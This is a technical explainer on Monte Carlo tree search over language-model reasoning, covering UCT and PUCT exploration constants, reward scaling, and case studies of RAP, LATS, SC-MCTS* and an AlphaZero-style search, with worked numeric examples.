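# Monte Carlo tree search over language-model reasoning: exploration, exploitation and the limits of fixed settings

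## How Monte Carlo tree search chooses which line of reasoning to extend

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) finds a good sequence of decisions when there are too many to examine them all. It grows a tree of partial solutions, samples how each tends to turn out, and spends most of its effort on the branches with the best results so far. Rémi Coulom introduced the method in 2006 for computer Go, and it later became a core part of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated professional Go players. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, programs that write text one small piece (a token) at a time. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the language-model version has no opponent whose replies it must allow for, as a Go program does, and simply looks for a good sequence of reasoning steps.

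The steps the search tries depend on a few parameters that engineers usually fix before running it on any questions. The most important one controls how much effort goes to branches the search has rarely explored. If it is too low, the search settles on a branch that looked good early, and if it is too high, the search keeps returning to unproductive branches. Several groups have therefore proposed methods that adjust the parameters while the search runs. Some present these methods as a remedy for hallucination, in which a model makes statements that are false or unsupported by the evidence it was given.

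### One chain, many chains, a tree

A language model that reasons in a single chain writes one step at a time, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose it is asked, "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" and starts by adding 20% of $80, which gives $96. The discount applied to the old price, so the right step was to divide $80 by 0.8, which gives $100. The model may later write a correction, but it cannot delete the faulty step, which stays in the input for every later one. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, describe this as error propagation and note that it worsens as chains get longer. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten steps is free of error only about 60% of the time.

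An obvious remedy is to write several chains. In self-consistency, the model samples several complete answers and the program keeps the most common final answer. In best-of-N, the model independently samples N complete answers and the program keeps the one rated highest by a verifier, a model or program that scores steps or answers. Neither method can redirect computation away from a bad step partway through a chain. If eight chains out of ten start by adding $16, four fifths of the computation goes into finishing the same mistake, and the majority vote returns $96.

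A search tree lets the program intervene earlier in the reasoning. Each node is a partial chain of reasoning, made up of the question and the steps written so far. The root is the question alone. To get next steps, the program either sends a node's text to the model several times, with some randomness in the sampling, or asks for a list of alternatives in one prompt. For example, "Add 20% of $80" becomes one child of the root and "divide $80 by 0.8" becomes another.

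Text suits tree search unusually well. Most planning problems need a simulator that can undo moves, but a program searching over text only has to paste the earlier text back into the prompt, as Zhou and colleagues observe. The result of a step is also deterministic, because the new text is just the old text plus the step. Designers must still decide how much text counts as one step. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that finer steps allow more flexible guidance but multiply the branches and the computation required. In some of the systems they cover, a node is a whole answer and a branch is a rewrite of it.

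### The four phases of a simulation

MCTS repeats one cycle until its budget runs out. Each full pass through the cycle is a simulation, and it has four phases.

The pass begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program moves to the child with the highest score and repeats this until it reaches a node with no children. Then, in expansion, the model writes several alternative next steps from that node, each of which becomes a new child.

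In the evaluation phase, the program estimates how promising a new node is. It can use a rollout, in which the model completes the reasoning and the program scores the final answer. Alternatively, it can use a verifier to score the unfinished chain, such as a process reward model, which is trained to score single steps. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), developed by Zhou and colleagues, prompts the language model itself, rather than a trained verifier, to grade the partial chain. It combines that grade with a measure of how often the model proposed the same step when sampled repeatedly at that point.

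Backpropagation, the last phase, carries the score back up the path to the root. Every node on the path adds one to its visit count n and moves its average toward the new score r:

Q(new) = Q(old) + (r − Q(old)) / n

This average is the value estimate, Q. A single result can change a branch's Q a lot on the third visit but hardly changes it on the fiftieth.

Evaluating a position in a board game takes one pass through a modest neural network, but in a language-model search every expansion and rollout requires generating text. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, LATS used about 173,000 tokens on average for a question it answered correctly. Token use on this scale keeps the searches small, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

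### From slot machines to the UCT rule

The selection phase must choose between a branch that has done well and one that has barely been tried. Statisticians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Always playing the machine with the best record risks missing a better one that paid badly at first, while spreading the plays evenly wastes most of them on worse machines. The usual measure of success is regret, the gambler's expected loss compared with playing the best machine every time.

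Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a rule named UCB1 that ranks each machine by the optimistic end of the range in which its true average probably lies. The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that a machine has paid Q on average over n plays. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the chance that the true average exceeds Q by more than ε at no more than e^(−2nε²). Let the chance that the gambler will tolerate shrink as the total number of plays N grows, say as N^(−2c²). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for ε gives

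ε = c·√(ln N / n)

Auer and colleagues used c = √2, about 1.41, which holds the chance to N^(−4).

In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, carried the rule over to trees. They treated every node as a bandit problem of its own, with the branches as the machines and the results further down as the payoffs. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects the branch a with the highest

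score(a) = Q(a) + c·√(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average score of the results reached so far through the branch, n(a) is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favors branches that have scored well. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the search visits the branch and grows slowly, through the logarithm, each time the search visits a sibling instead, so UCT never permanently abandons a branch. An unvisited branch has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every branch once before comparing them. The exploration constant c, which some papers write as w, C or λ, sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average.

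One flaw in the gambling analogy is that a gambler loses money on every poor play, while a search only uses up computation on a poor branch and is judged by the answer it finally returns. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for sequential decisions of this kind. Language-model systems still adopted UCT, along with a variant from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

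### Adding the model's own preferences

The AlphaZero variant, PUCT, also takes account of how probable the model itself considers each step:

score(a) = Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

P(a) is that probability, called the prior. A step that the model considers likely gets a larger bonus, so the search visits it sooner. PUCT also replaces √(ln N / n) with √N / (1 + n), which makes a branch's bonus grow faster with N while the branch goes unvisited and fall faster with n as the search visits it. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, notes that this form came from experiment and that other researchers justified it theoretically only later.

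The prior reduces wasted simulations when there are many branches and the model's probabilities are reliable. It also removes a safeguard, because an unvisited branch now has a finite bonus and the search can keep passing it over. Suppose that c is 1, that the model gives one step a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, and that the favored branch has an average value of 0.6 while the untried branch starts at zero. The search then doesn't try the second branch until the parent has had about 180 visits, so a search of 50 simulations never reaches it.

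In language-model reasoning, unlike in board games, a step consists of many tokens. Its probability is the product of the token probabilities, so a long step looks less likely than a short one unless the designer corrects for length.

### The settings that engineers fix in advance

A typical search has four settings: the exploration constant c, the branching width (the number of alternative next steps generated from one node), the maximum tree depth, and the number of simulations. The table gives the values Zhou and colleagues used for LATS and the ranges Wei and colleagues list as typical in their 2026 survey.

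| Source | Task | Simulations or rollouts | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Programming | 8 | width 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Online shopping, arithmetic puzzles | 30 | width 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | HotPotQA | 50 | width 5 |
| Wei and colleagues | Mathematics and logic | 16–128 | c from 1 to 4, depth 8–20 |
| Wei and colleagues | Code | 16–64 | 5–50 samples |
| Wei and colleagues | Agents acting in an environment | 20–50 | high c |

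The choice of values affects the results. When Zhou and colleagues raised the width from 3 to 5 to 10 on HotPotQA, the share of exactly matching answers rose from 58% to 63% to 65%. Raising the number of simulations from 10 to 30 to 50 increased it from 44% to 52% to 61%. They used 100 questions, so each percentage point is one question. The search also received feedback on whether each finished answer was correct. This feedback does not exist outside a benchmark, and it makes every extra simulation another chance to find an answer that is confirmed as correct. Retries alone do not explain the whole effect, because ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with lookups, scored 42% with 250 independent attempts. RAP, a 2023 system that also runs MCTS on a language model, scored 54% with the same lookups.

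These comparisons vary width and budget. The effect of the exploration constant is harder to judge from results and is easiest to follow in a single selection.

### Ten visits and two branches

Suppose that the search on the jacket question has passed through the root ten times. Branch A, "add 20% of $80", has had 8 visits and has an average score of 0.6 from an imperfect verifier. Branch B, "divide $80 by 0.8", has had 2 visits and has an average of 0.5. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so that

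score(A) = 0.6 + c·√(2.303 / 8) = 0.6 + 0.536c

score(B) = 0.5 + c·√(2.303 / 2) = 0.5 + 1.073c

B's value is 0.1 lower than A's, but its exploration bonus is 0.537c higher, so UCT picks B only if c exceeds about 0.19. With c = 1, A scores 1.14 and B scores 1.57, so the search picks B, the correct step.

With c = 0.1, the visit goes to A. If the averages stay where they are, A gets the next 25 visits as well, and B is not visited again until the parent has reached 35 visits. A search with a budget of 30 simulations would therefore end with only two visits to B, the correct step. This is premature convergence, in which the search concentrates on one branch before it has tested the alternatives enough to reject them. Two visits provide very little evidence about a step. One more completion through B with a score of 0.9 would raise its average to 0.63, above A's. If completions were scored only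 as right or wrong, a step from which 80% of completions succeed would still average 0.5 or less after two visits in 36% of cases.

The delay is also very sensitive to c. Halving c again, to 0.05, delays the selection of B until the parent has had more than 4,000 visits, because the bonus grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that count.

A large constant causes the opposite problem. With c = 10, the bonus far outweighs the averages, and after 50 visits each branch has had about 25, regardless of the verifier's scores. That may be useful if B is a different idea. But suppose the model's second suggestion had been "work out a fifth of $80 and add it on", which only rewords A. UCT uses only counts and scores, so it gives the paraphrase its own full bonus, and with c = 1 it would visit the paraphrase for the same reason it visited the correct step before. Such visits are wasted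 search, meaning budget used on branches that add no new information. No single value of c can make UCT explore the neglected idea but skip the paraphrase, because the formula treats them identically.

PUCT puts B at a further disadvantage if the model assigns A a higher probability. The bonuses are c·P(A)·√10/9 and c·P(B)·√10/3. If P(A) is at least three times P(B), A's bonus is at least as large as B's, and no value of c selects B at this point. This case is realistic because a common mistake is often a probable continuation.

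### When the scale of the scores changes

If the verifier grades the same reasoning out of 10 instead of out of 1, A's average becomes 6 and B's becomes 5. The value of c above which the search picks B rises from about 0.19 to about 1.9. With c = 1, A now scores 6.54 and B scores 6.07, so the search picks A, the wrong step, when it previously picked B, the correct one. Multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect on the search's choices as dividing c by that number.

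In the theory behind UCT, the bonus also depends on the range of payoffs. The form of Hoeffding's inequality above assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and a wider range needs a proportionally larger bonus. Kocsis and Szepesvári multiplied the bonus by the depth of the tree in their main theorem, because the rewards on a path of D steps can total D if each step earns up to 1. Someone who copies a constant from one system into another with a different verifier unknowingly omits this correction.

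Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025) point out in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* that if the constant is far below the scale of Q, UCT becomes a greedy rule that always takes the branch with the best average. If the constant is far above that scale, UCT picks branches more or less uniformly. The spread of the values matters more than their size, since adding 10 to both averages in the example leaves the threshold at 0.19. A verifier that scores every plausible step between 0.80 and 0.82 therefore pushes a search with c = 1 toward uniform choice, even though its scores lie between 0 and 1.

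Their remedy sets the constant c, at each point in the search, to twice the standard deviation of all the Q values in the tree. To calculate this, the program needs only a running count, sum and sum of squares, which it can update during backpropagation. If the rewards grow tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and the choice of branch stays the same. In the jacket example, with A and B as the whole tree, the rule gives c = 0.1 on the original scores and c = 1 on the larger ones, and picks A both times. The rule doesn't guarantee enough exploration, though, and in this example the search explores too little.

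Schmöcker and colleagues compared twelve ways of setting the constant, including a fixed value, on 17 planning tasks and 11 two-player games such as chess and Connect 4. They ran 100, 500 and 2,500 simulations per decision, averaged at least 2,000 runs for each data point, and tried a range of multipliers for every method. When each method had to use one setting for all tasks, twice the standard deviation did about 40% better on average than the best fixed constant, which was 16. When they tuned both methods separately for each task, the advantage shrank to about 4%, so most of the gain comes from not having to retune. Results also varied by task. Using the standard deviation raised the score from 34 to 83 in a route-planning task with 2,500 simulations, but the fixed constant did slightly better in a wildlife-protection task with 100 simulations.

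An advantage remained in the two-player games, where all rewards share one scale. The researchers suggest that the spread of values also indicates how uncertain the search still is, and therefore how much exploration it needs. Matching exploration to uncertainty would be the more interesting benefit for language models, because a system usually keeps one verifier and c could be tuned to that verifier's reward scale.

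The tests, however, used games and planning tasks with exact rules and true rewards, and involved no language model. They also left out deterministic single-agent problems, the class that includes step-by-step reasoning. Another problem is that a standard deviation is unreliable when there are few scores. If the first few steps in a small tree all score 0.7, the standard deviation is zero, the bonus disappears, and the search follows whichever branch next scores slightly higher.

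Another way to avoid the problem is to rescale the values themselves. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, does this in its version of PUCT (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou, Hubert and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). It maps the lowest Q in the tree to 0 and the highest to 1, because scores in Atari games have no common scale. In the single-setting comparison by Schmöcker and colleagues, a constant based on this range came second to one based on the standard deviation. The range depends only on the two most extreme values, so one outlying verifier score can widen it and shrink the rescaled differences between all the other values in the tree.

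### A guarantee for searches that run much longer

Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that under UCT, the probability of choosing the wrong branch at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, later found the proof incomplete. It assumed that samples are independent, but what a node receives depends on choices the search makes further down the tree. They restored the result for a bonus that replaces √(ln N) with N^(1/4), and later theoretical work, such as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), also uses polynomial bonuses. A suitable form of the rule therefore corrects premature convergence in the long run, but a language-model search often stops after 5 to 50 simulations.

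For the plain bandit problem, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 plays an inferior machine at most about 8·ln N / Δ² times on average, plus a small constant, where N is the total number of plays and Δ is the gap between that machine's true average and the best one. With 50 plays, the limit is about 3,100 for a gap of 0.1 and about 130 for a gap of 0.5. Both exceed 50, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at these gaps for a run this short, although UCB1 usually does better than its worst case. For a gap of 0.1, the limit drops below the total number of plays only at around 7,100 plays.

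Finding the best move in a tree takes longer than finding the best option in a single bandit problem. Kocsis and Szepesvári found that on artificial two-player game trees with B moves per position and a depth of D, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) simulations to settle on the correct move. With five branches and eight steps, that is about 625 simulations, more than ten times a budget of 50. Reasoning is not a two-player game, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

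Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a far harder tree to search, in which wrong turns earn fairly high rewards. With a depth of 20, leaving the correct path at the first step yields 0.95, leaving it at the second yields 0.90, and so on; only a path with every step right yields 1. The correct path therefore looks worse the further the search follows it, until the very end. Even with a larger exploration bonus than UCT's, the search needs at least 10^156837 simulations to find the full reward. They designed the tree to be difficult, and real problems are presumably easier. But it is familiar in mathematics for a wrong approach to earn steady partial credit while the right one looks unpromising until its last line.

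Tree search can work with a small simulation budget. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran MuZero with 800 simulations per move in Go, chess and shogi but only 50 in Atari games, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned an effective policy with 6, fewer than the number of available actions. The search relied on a network that had learned over a great many games to predict how each position would turn out, and when the scorer is good enough, search has little left to discover.

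Language-model searches use weaker scorers, and running more simulations does not correct their errors. Shah and colleagues show that after n simulations, the error of the value at the root is at most δ·ε₀ plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. Here ε₀ is the error of the scores at the leaves, and δ is a factor below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree but not on n. The second term approaches zero as the search continues, but the first term, a share of the scorer's error, does not. The theorem covers problems in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. LATS does not discount later rewards, so even the reduction by δ may not apply to it.

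If the verifier consistently scores $96 above $100 in the jacket question, more simulations only push the search further toward $96. Wei and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that when scores are only weakly related to correctness, search over-exploits misleading ones, so much that extra rollouts can lower accuracy.

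## A default exploration constant: RAP on block-stacking plans

RAP (Reasoning via Planning) was one of the first systems to run MCTS on a language model through prompts alone. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* and built it on LLaMA-33B. Both the system and the model are now far out of date, but later researchers used RAP as a baseline, and one group tested whether its exploration constant had any effect.

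### One model in three roles

RAP alternates between actions and the states they produce, whereas a language model that writes a plan as a single chain lists only the actions. RAP first prompts the model to propose an action, then prompts the same model to act as a "world model" and describe the resulting state. A third prompt has the model judge whether the step is correct, and RAP uses the probability of the word "Yes" as a score.

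Actions, states and rewards depend on the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, an action is a sub-question and the next state contains its answer. The model answers each sub-question several times, and the fraction of attempts that give the most common answer measures its confidence. The reward combines this fraction with the model's judgment of whether the sub-question helps.

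Blocksworld is a planning benchmark in which an agent rearranges colored blocks into given stacks. The agent can pick up, put down, stack or unstack one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it. The rules are simple enough for the program to list the valid actions, so the model only has to rank them and predict their effects. The first reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to an action after reading some solved examples. The second grows with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets and becomes very large when it meets them all, which ensures that the program chooses a finished plan. The main Blocksworld runs did not use the self-evaluation prompt.

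RAP selects branches with UCT, where w is the exploration constant. To suit a small search budget, its rollouts are greedy, taking the action with the best immediate reward at every step. Untried actions also get a provisional value, based on a reward that takes little compute. Hao and colleagues consider this prior knowledge crucial when the number of simulations is limited.

### Two simulations of one plan

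Hao and colleagues describe a case in which the model pursues the second of two goals first, which blocks the other. The example below has the same problem, with rewards invented for illustration. A red, a blue and an orange block start on the table. The plan must put the red block on the blue one and the orange block on the red one in at most four actions. The reward for each action is its log-probability plus 1 for every goal condition met afterwards, and a branch's value Q is the average reward per step.

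| Step | Simulation 1 | Reward | Simulation 2, if it starts with red | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up orange | −0.5 | pick up red | −1.2 |
| 2 | stack orange on red | 0.7 | stack red on blue | 0.6 |
| 3 | pick up blue | 0.0 | pick up orange | 0.7 |
| 4 | put down blue | 0.2 | stack orange on red | very large |

In the first simulation, the model assigns a probability of 0.61 to picking up the orange block, 0.30 to the red and 0.09 to the blue. Stacking orange on red meets one goal immediately but traps the red block underneath. The path ends with one of the two goals met and an average reward of 0.1.

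The start of the second simulation depends on w. "Pick up orange" now has a Q of 0.1 from one visit, while "pick up red" has only its provisional value of −1.2. UCT divides by the number of visits, which is zero for the red block, so this example adds one to every count:

score(orange) = 0.1 + w·√(ln 2 / 2) = 0.1 + 0.589w

score(red) = −1.2 + w·√(ln 2 / 1) = −1.2 + 0.833w

The search selects red next only if w is above about 5.3. With w = 6, it tries picking up the red block and finds the plan. With w = 1, it returns to the orange block, although no four-action plan that starts there can succeed. If the average for orange stays at 0.1, the search with this lower w first tries red in its 19th simulation, and RAP's Blocksworld runs had 10 or 20 simulations.

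The reward-scale problem recurs here because log-probabilities easily differ by more than 1, and an exploration bonus with w = 1 cannot make up that difference quickly.

### What RAP achieved

Hao and colleagues grouped the test problems by the smallest number of actions that solves them.

| Method | 2 steps (30 problems) | 4 steps (57) | 6 steps (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain | 17% | 2% | 0% |
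| LLaMA-33B, ten chains, any one correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one chain | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 simulations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 simulations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Across all problems, RAP with 20 simulations solved 64%, while GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one RAP used, solved about 48%. RAP's lead came from the shorter plans, and at six steps the two were nearly level. Going from 10 to 20 simulations hardly changed RAP's success rate at four steps but added 16 percentage points at six, so ten simulations were too few for the longer problems.

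The gap between RAP and the ten chains can't be explained by better selection among finished plans, because the chains counted as a success if any one of them was right. But the program gave RAP help that the chains lacked, by offering it only valid actions and checking each predicted state against the goal. The rewards also mattered. In a separate test, RAP solved 88% of problems with both rewards, 46% with the action probability alone, 21% with the goal count alone and 2% with neither. Hao and colleagues reported no such test for the exploration constant, w.

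On GSM8K the advantage was smaller. RAP answered 48.6% of questions correctly with ten simulations, and 51.6% when it pooled the answers from all ten. Self-consistency with ten samples scored 46.8%. RAP scored 40.0% with a single simulation, compared with 29.4% for a single ordinary chain. More than half of the gain from 29.4% to 48.6% therefore came from the first simulation, when the search had no statistics from earlier simulations to use.

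### A constant too small for its rewards

A year later, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, tested newer models, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, on Blocksworld. They argue that earlier language-model searches, including RAP, often set the exploration constant to 1 by default, without enough experiments to find a good value.

To test the exploration constant c by itself, the SC-MCTS* paper reduces RAP and SC-MCTS* to the same basic search with the same single reward, the log-likelihood of an action, and compares accuracy at different values of c. RAP's constant proved "too small to function effectively", while the one chosen for SC-MCTS* suited the size of the rewards. Two search trees in the paper show that the search tends to revisit old paths with RAP's constant, often reaching dead ends, and is more likely to open new nodes with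 the SC-MCTS* constant.

The reward makes this result plausible. A log-likelihood is a sum of one negative number per token, so two actions can easily differ by several points. With c = 1 and ten visits to the parent, the bonus for a branch visited once is only about 1.5.

SC-MCTS* also changes the rewards, so its overall gain should not be credited to the constant. It adds a contrastive reward, which measures how much the large model's token predictions differ from those of a much smaller model. It puts the three rewards on a common scale using their means and standard deviations. During backpropagation, it favors paths that make steady progress. Gao and colleagues added these parts one at a time on six-step problems, starting from a search whose rewards were random numbers.

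| Version | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 55.92% | – |
| + contrastive reward | 62.50% | 6.58 |
| + log-likelihood | 67.76% | 5.26 |
| + self-evaluation | 70.39% | 2.63 |
| + common scale for the rewards | 73.68% | 3.29 |
| + retuned c | 78.95% | 5.27 |
| + new backpropagation | 80.92% | 1.97 |

The new rewards and their scaling account for almost 18 percentage points of the improvement, and the new constant for about 5. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 152 problems, so the new constant solved only eight more, and chance may have contributed. The researchers also added the parts in only one order, and changing the constant might help more or less with other rewards. Still, the 5-point gain came after they had put the rewards on a common scale, so normalization alone had not made the old constant adequate.

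The difference between the full RAP and SC-MCTS* is smaller than the differences in the sweep. On the harder version of the six-step problems, RAP with Llama-3.1-70B solved 78.3%, four problems fewer than the complete SC-MCTS*. Averaged over plans of all lengths, SC-MCTS* led by 1.7 to 3.6 points, depending on the model and the difficulty. Either the small constant did RAP little harm, or other parts of RAP made up for it.

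The first row of the table is also puzzling. Gao and colleagues state that the reward model almost entirely determines how well the search does, yet their search solved 56% of problems with random rewards, while a single chain from Llama-3.1-70B solved 34%. When Hao and colleagues removed the rewards from RAP, it solved 2%. The two searches must differ in more than their rewards. One known difference is that Gao and colleagues computed each new state by rule, whereas RAP used the language model to predict it.

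The number of simulations was also fixed. Accuracy rose steadily over the first seven simulations and more slowly after that. The main experiments used ten simulations for every problem, whether it needed two steps or twelve. In the easier version of the test, where the worked examples in the prompt took as many steps as the problem, SC-MCTS* with Llama-3.1-70B solved all the two-step problems but only 19% of the twelve-step ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fixed limit penalizes long plans and propose adjusting it to plan length, though they also mention that their output format may work poorly with long prompts.

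Search also took much more compute. The SC-MCTS* runs with Llama-3.1-70B used about 300 GPU hours, compared with 7 for single chains from the same model. Single chains from the larger Llama-3.1-405B used about 75 hours and did roughly as well on average, with 58.5% on the easier version and 59.2% on the harder one, against 60.3% and 58.6% for SC-MCTS*.

Gao and colleagues warn that their constant may need retuning on new datasets. It is therefore a better fixed value for one task and one set of rewards, and they found it through extensive experiments on problems whose solutions a program could check.

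### Three values in LATS

Zhou and colleagues also used a default of 1 in LATS, but they tested other values. With everything else unchanged, LATS correctly answered 63 of 100 HotPotQA questions with a constant of 1, 63 with 2 and 55 with 0.5. As in the Blocksworld result, too small a constant hurt performance and a larger one did not.

They also tended to see faster convergence with the constant set to 2, even though a larger bonus spreads the search over more branches. A likely reason is that the benchmark gives feedback on finished answers, so the search can stop at its first success and trying different branches early helps. Without that feedback, a wider search would also produce more wrong answers for the verifier to reject.

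The exploration constant affected accuracy less than the scorer did. When Zhou and colleagues removed the language model's grades for partial chains, accuracy fell to 37%. They conclude that the best constant depends on the environment and the complexity of its states. Published values differ accordingly; HaluSearch, a later system for reducing hallucination, uses 0.4, for example. These values can be compared only between systems that score steps on the same scale.

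### A search that would not settle

An exploration bonus can also be too strong. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) wanted to teach models to explore and backtrack within a single chain by training them on records of a search, including its wrong turns. To produce such a record, they ran MCTS with Gemini 1.5 Pro on one mathematics problem, which the model had solved in 8 of 128 independent attempts.

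In this problem, p is a polynomial of degree 2n with leading coefficient 1, where n is even and p(1/k) = k² for k = ±1, ±2, …, ±n. The task is to find the other real numbers x for which p(1/x) = x². Multiplying p(1/x) − x² by x²ⁿ gives a polynomial of degree 2n + 2. Since 2n of its roots are known, the remaining factor is a quadratic, −x² + Bx + C. Comparing coefficients gives B = 0 and C = 1/(n!)², so x = ±1/n!.

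The program scored each partial solution by having the model complete it 128 times and counting how many completions reached the true answer, so a value of 1.0 means that all 128 succeeded. The search still kept backtracking, sometimes from states valued at 1.0. In the printed record, it establishes that B is zero, reaches a value of 1.0, and then derives the same fact and writes out the same factorization several more times in nearly the same words. Such a tree used up to 20 million tokens, more than a hundred times the average LATS needed for a question it answered correctly. It cost about $100 and could take half an hour.

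Xiang and colleagues believe that the exploration bonus caused this, and an example shows how it could. Suppose a node has had 20 visits, 18 to a branch with an average of 1.0 and two to a branch with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, UCT scores the first branch 1 + √(ln 20 / 18) = 1.41 and the second 0.5 + √(ln 20 / 2) = 1.72. The search therefore visits the second branch next, even though it fails half the time and the first has never failed. A constant of 1 is large when scores lie between 0 and 1, although it was too small for RAP's log-probabilities.

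This remains a hypothesis, because cost kept Xiang and colleagues from varying the search settings extensively. They do not state the value of their exploration constant, c. Their printed formula also swaps the two visit counts, which would make the bonus grow as the search returned to a branch. This is probably a misprint, but if the program used the formula as printed, the repetition would have a different cause. The lack of a stopping rule may also have contributed to the repetition. Once all 128 completions from a state are correct, the problem is effectively solved, and the program could end the search whatever the value of c.

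They also tried an alternative that needs less computation, a search loosely based on the classic pathfinding method A*. It keeps a list of all unexplored partial solutions and always extends the one with the highest value, with no bonus for rarely visited branches. On the same problem, it backtracked less, and mostly around a few key steps. This fits their explanation, but one problem is weak evidence, and the two methods differ in more than the bonus.

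The record also shows that a step can receive a high value even when its reasoning contains an error. In one step valued at 1.0, the model gives the coefficient of x²ⁿ⁺¹ as B·(n!)², up to a sign, when it is B. B = 0 follows either way, so every completion still reached the right answer and the error did not lower the step's value.

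## AlphaZero-style search: accuracy that falls as the budget grows

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on two benchmarks, an AlphaZero-style search solved fewer problems with a large budget than with a medium one. Wasting part of the budget should not by itself make a search do worse as the budget grows. The paper's replacement, ReSCALE, changes how the search chooses steps but not the language model or its training.

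### A search that commits to one step at a time

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) developed the baseline search in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. Each step is one line of text. The program rescales the probabilities of the sampled lines to add up to 1, so that PUCT can use them as priors.

The search needs no rollouts because a value network predicts from an unfinished solution whether the final answer will be right. The network is built from the same language model, with an extra output that gives a single number. Ugadiarov and colleagues trained it on 51 sampled solutions per training question, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

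RAP starts every simulation from the question, but AlphaZero-style search builds its answer one step at a time. It runs a full set of simulations from the current node, then picks a step with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where N(a) is the step's visit count and τ is a temperature. A lower τ makes the most visited step more likely to be chosen. The chosen step becomes the new root, and the search repeats from there. Feng and colleagues point out that the search cannot later undo a wrong step.

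Ugadiarov and colleagues tested the baseline and ReSCALE on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. They used Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on the training questions of each task.

| Task | Budget | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
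| Game24 | small | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24 | medium | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | large | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K the baseline's accuracy fell 3.1 points between the medium and the large budget, or about 40 of some 1,300 test questions. That left it level with best-of-32, which scored 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. On Game24 the baseline fell 1.4 points, which is roughly four of the 300 or so test puzzles in Feng and colleagues' version of the task and may be chance. Best-of-32 scored only 54.1% there.

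### How a wrong step collects the visits

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees that led to the baseline's wrong answers. A few steps had received most of the visits while others were barely explored, and this imbalance grew with the budget. Because the baseline's final choice favors the most visited step, it passed over alternatives that might have been better.

A single score that is too high by chance can start this. In the jacket question, suppose the model gives step A, "add 20% of $80", a probability of 0.6 and step B, "divide $80 by 0.8", a probability of 0.4. The value network scores A at 0.9 on the first visit, but scores everything below A at 0.5, and B and everything below it at 0.6. With c = 1 and unvisited steps starting at a value of zero, PUCT proceeds as follows.

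| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Step visited | Its average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 | A | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.57 | A | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.69 | A | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | A | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | B | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 1.09 | B | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.95 | B | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.88 | B | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.84 | A | 0.57 |

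B now has the better average, but A has six visits to B's four. The lucky score now has little effect on A's average, but the visits it led to still count in full. Choosing the step with the most visits therefore selects A, the wrong step.

More simulations would fix this mistake, since B catches up after 20 to 30 simulations and then slowly moves ahead. For accuracy to fall as the budget grows, the error has to grow too, which could happen if the value network consistently overestimates an answer's value.

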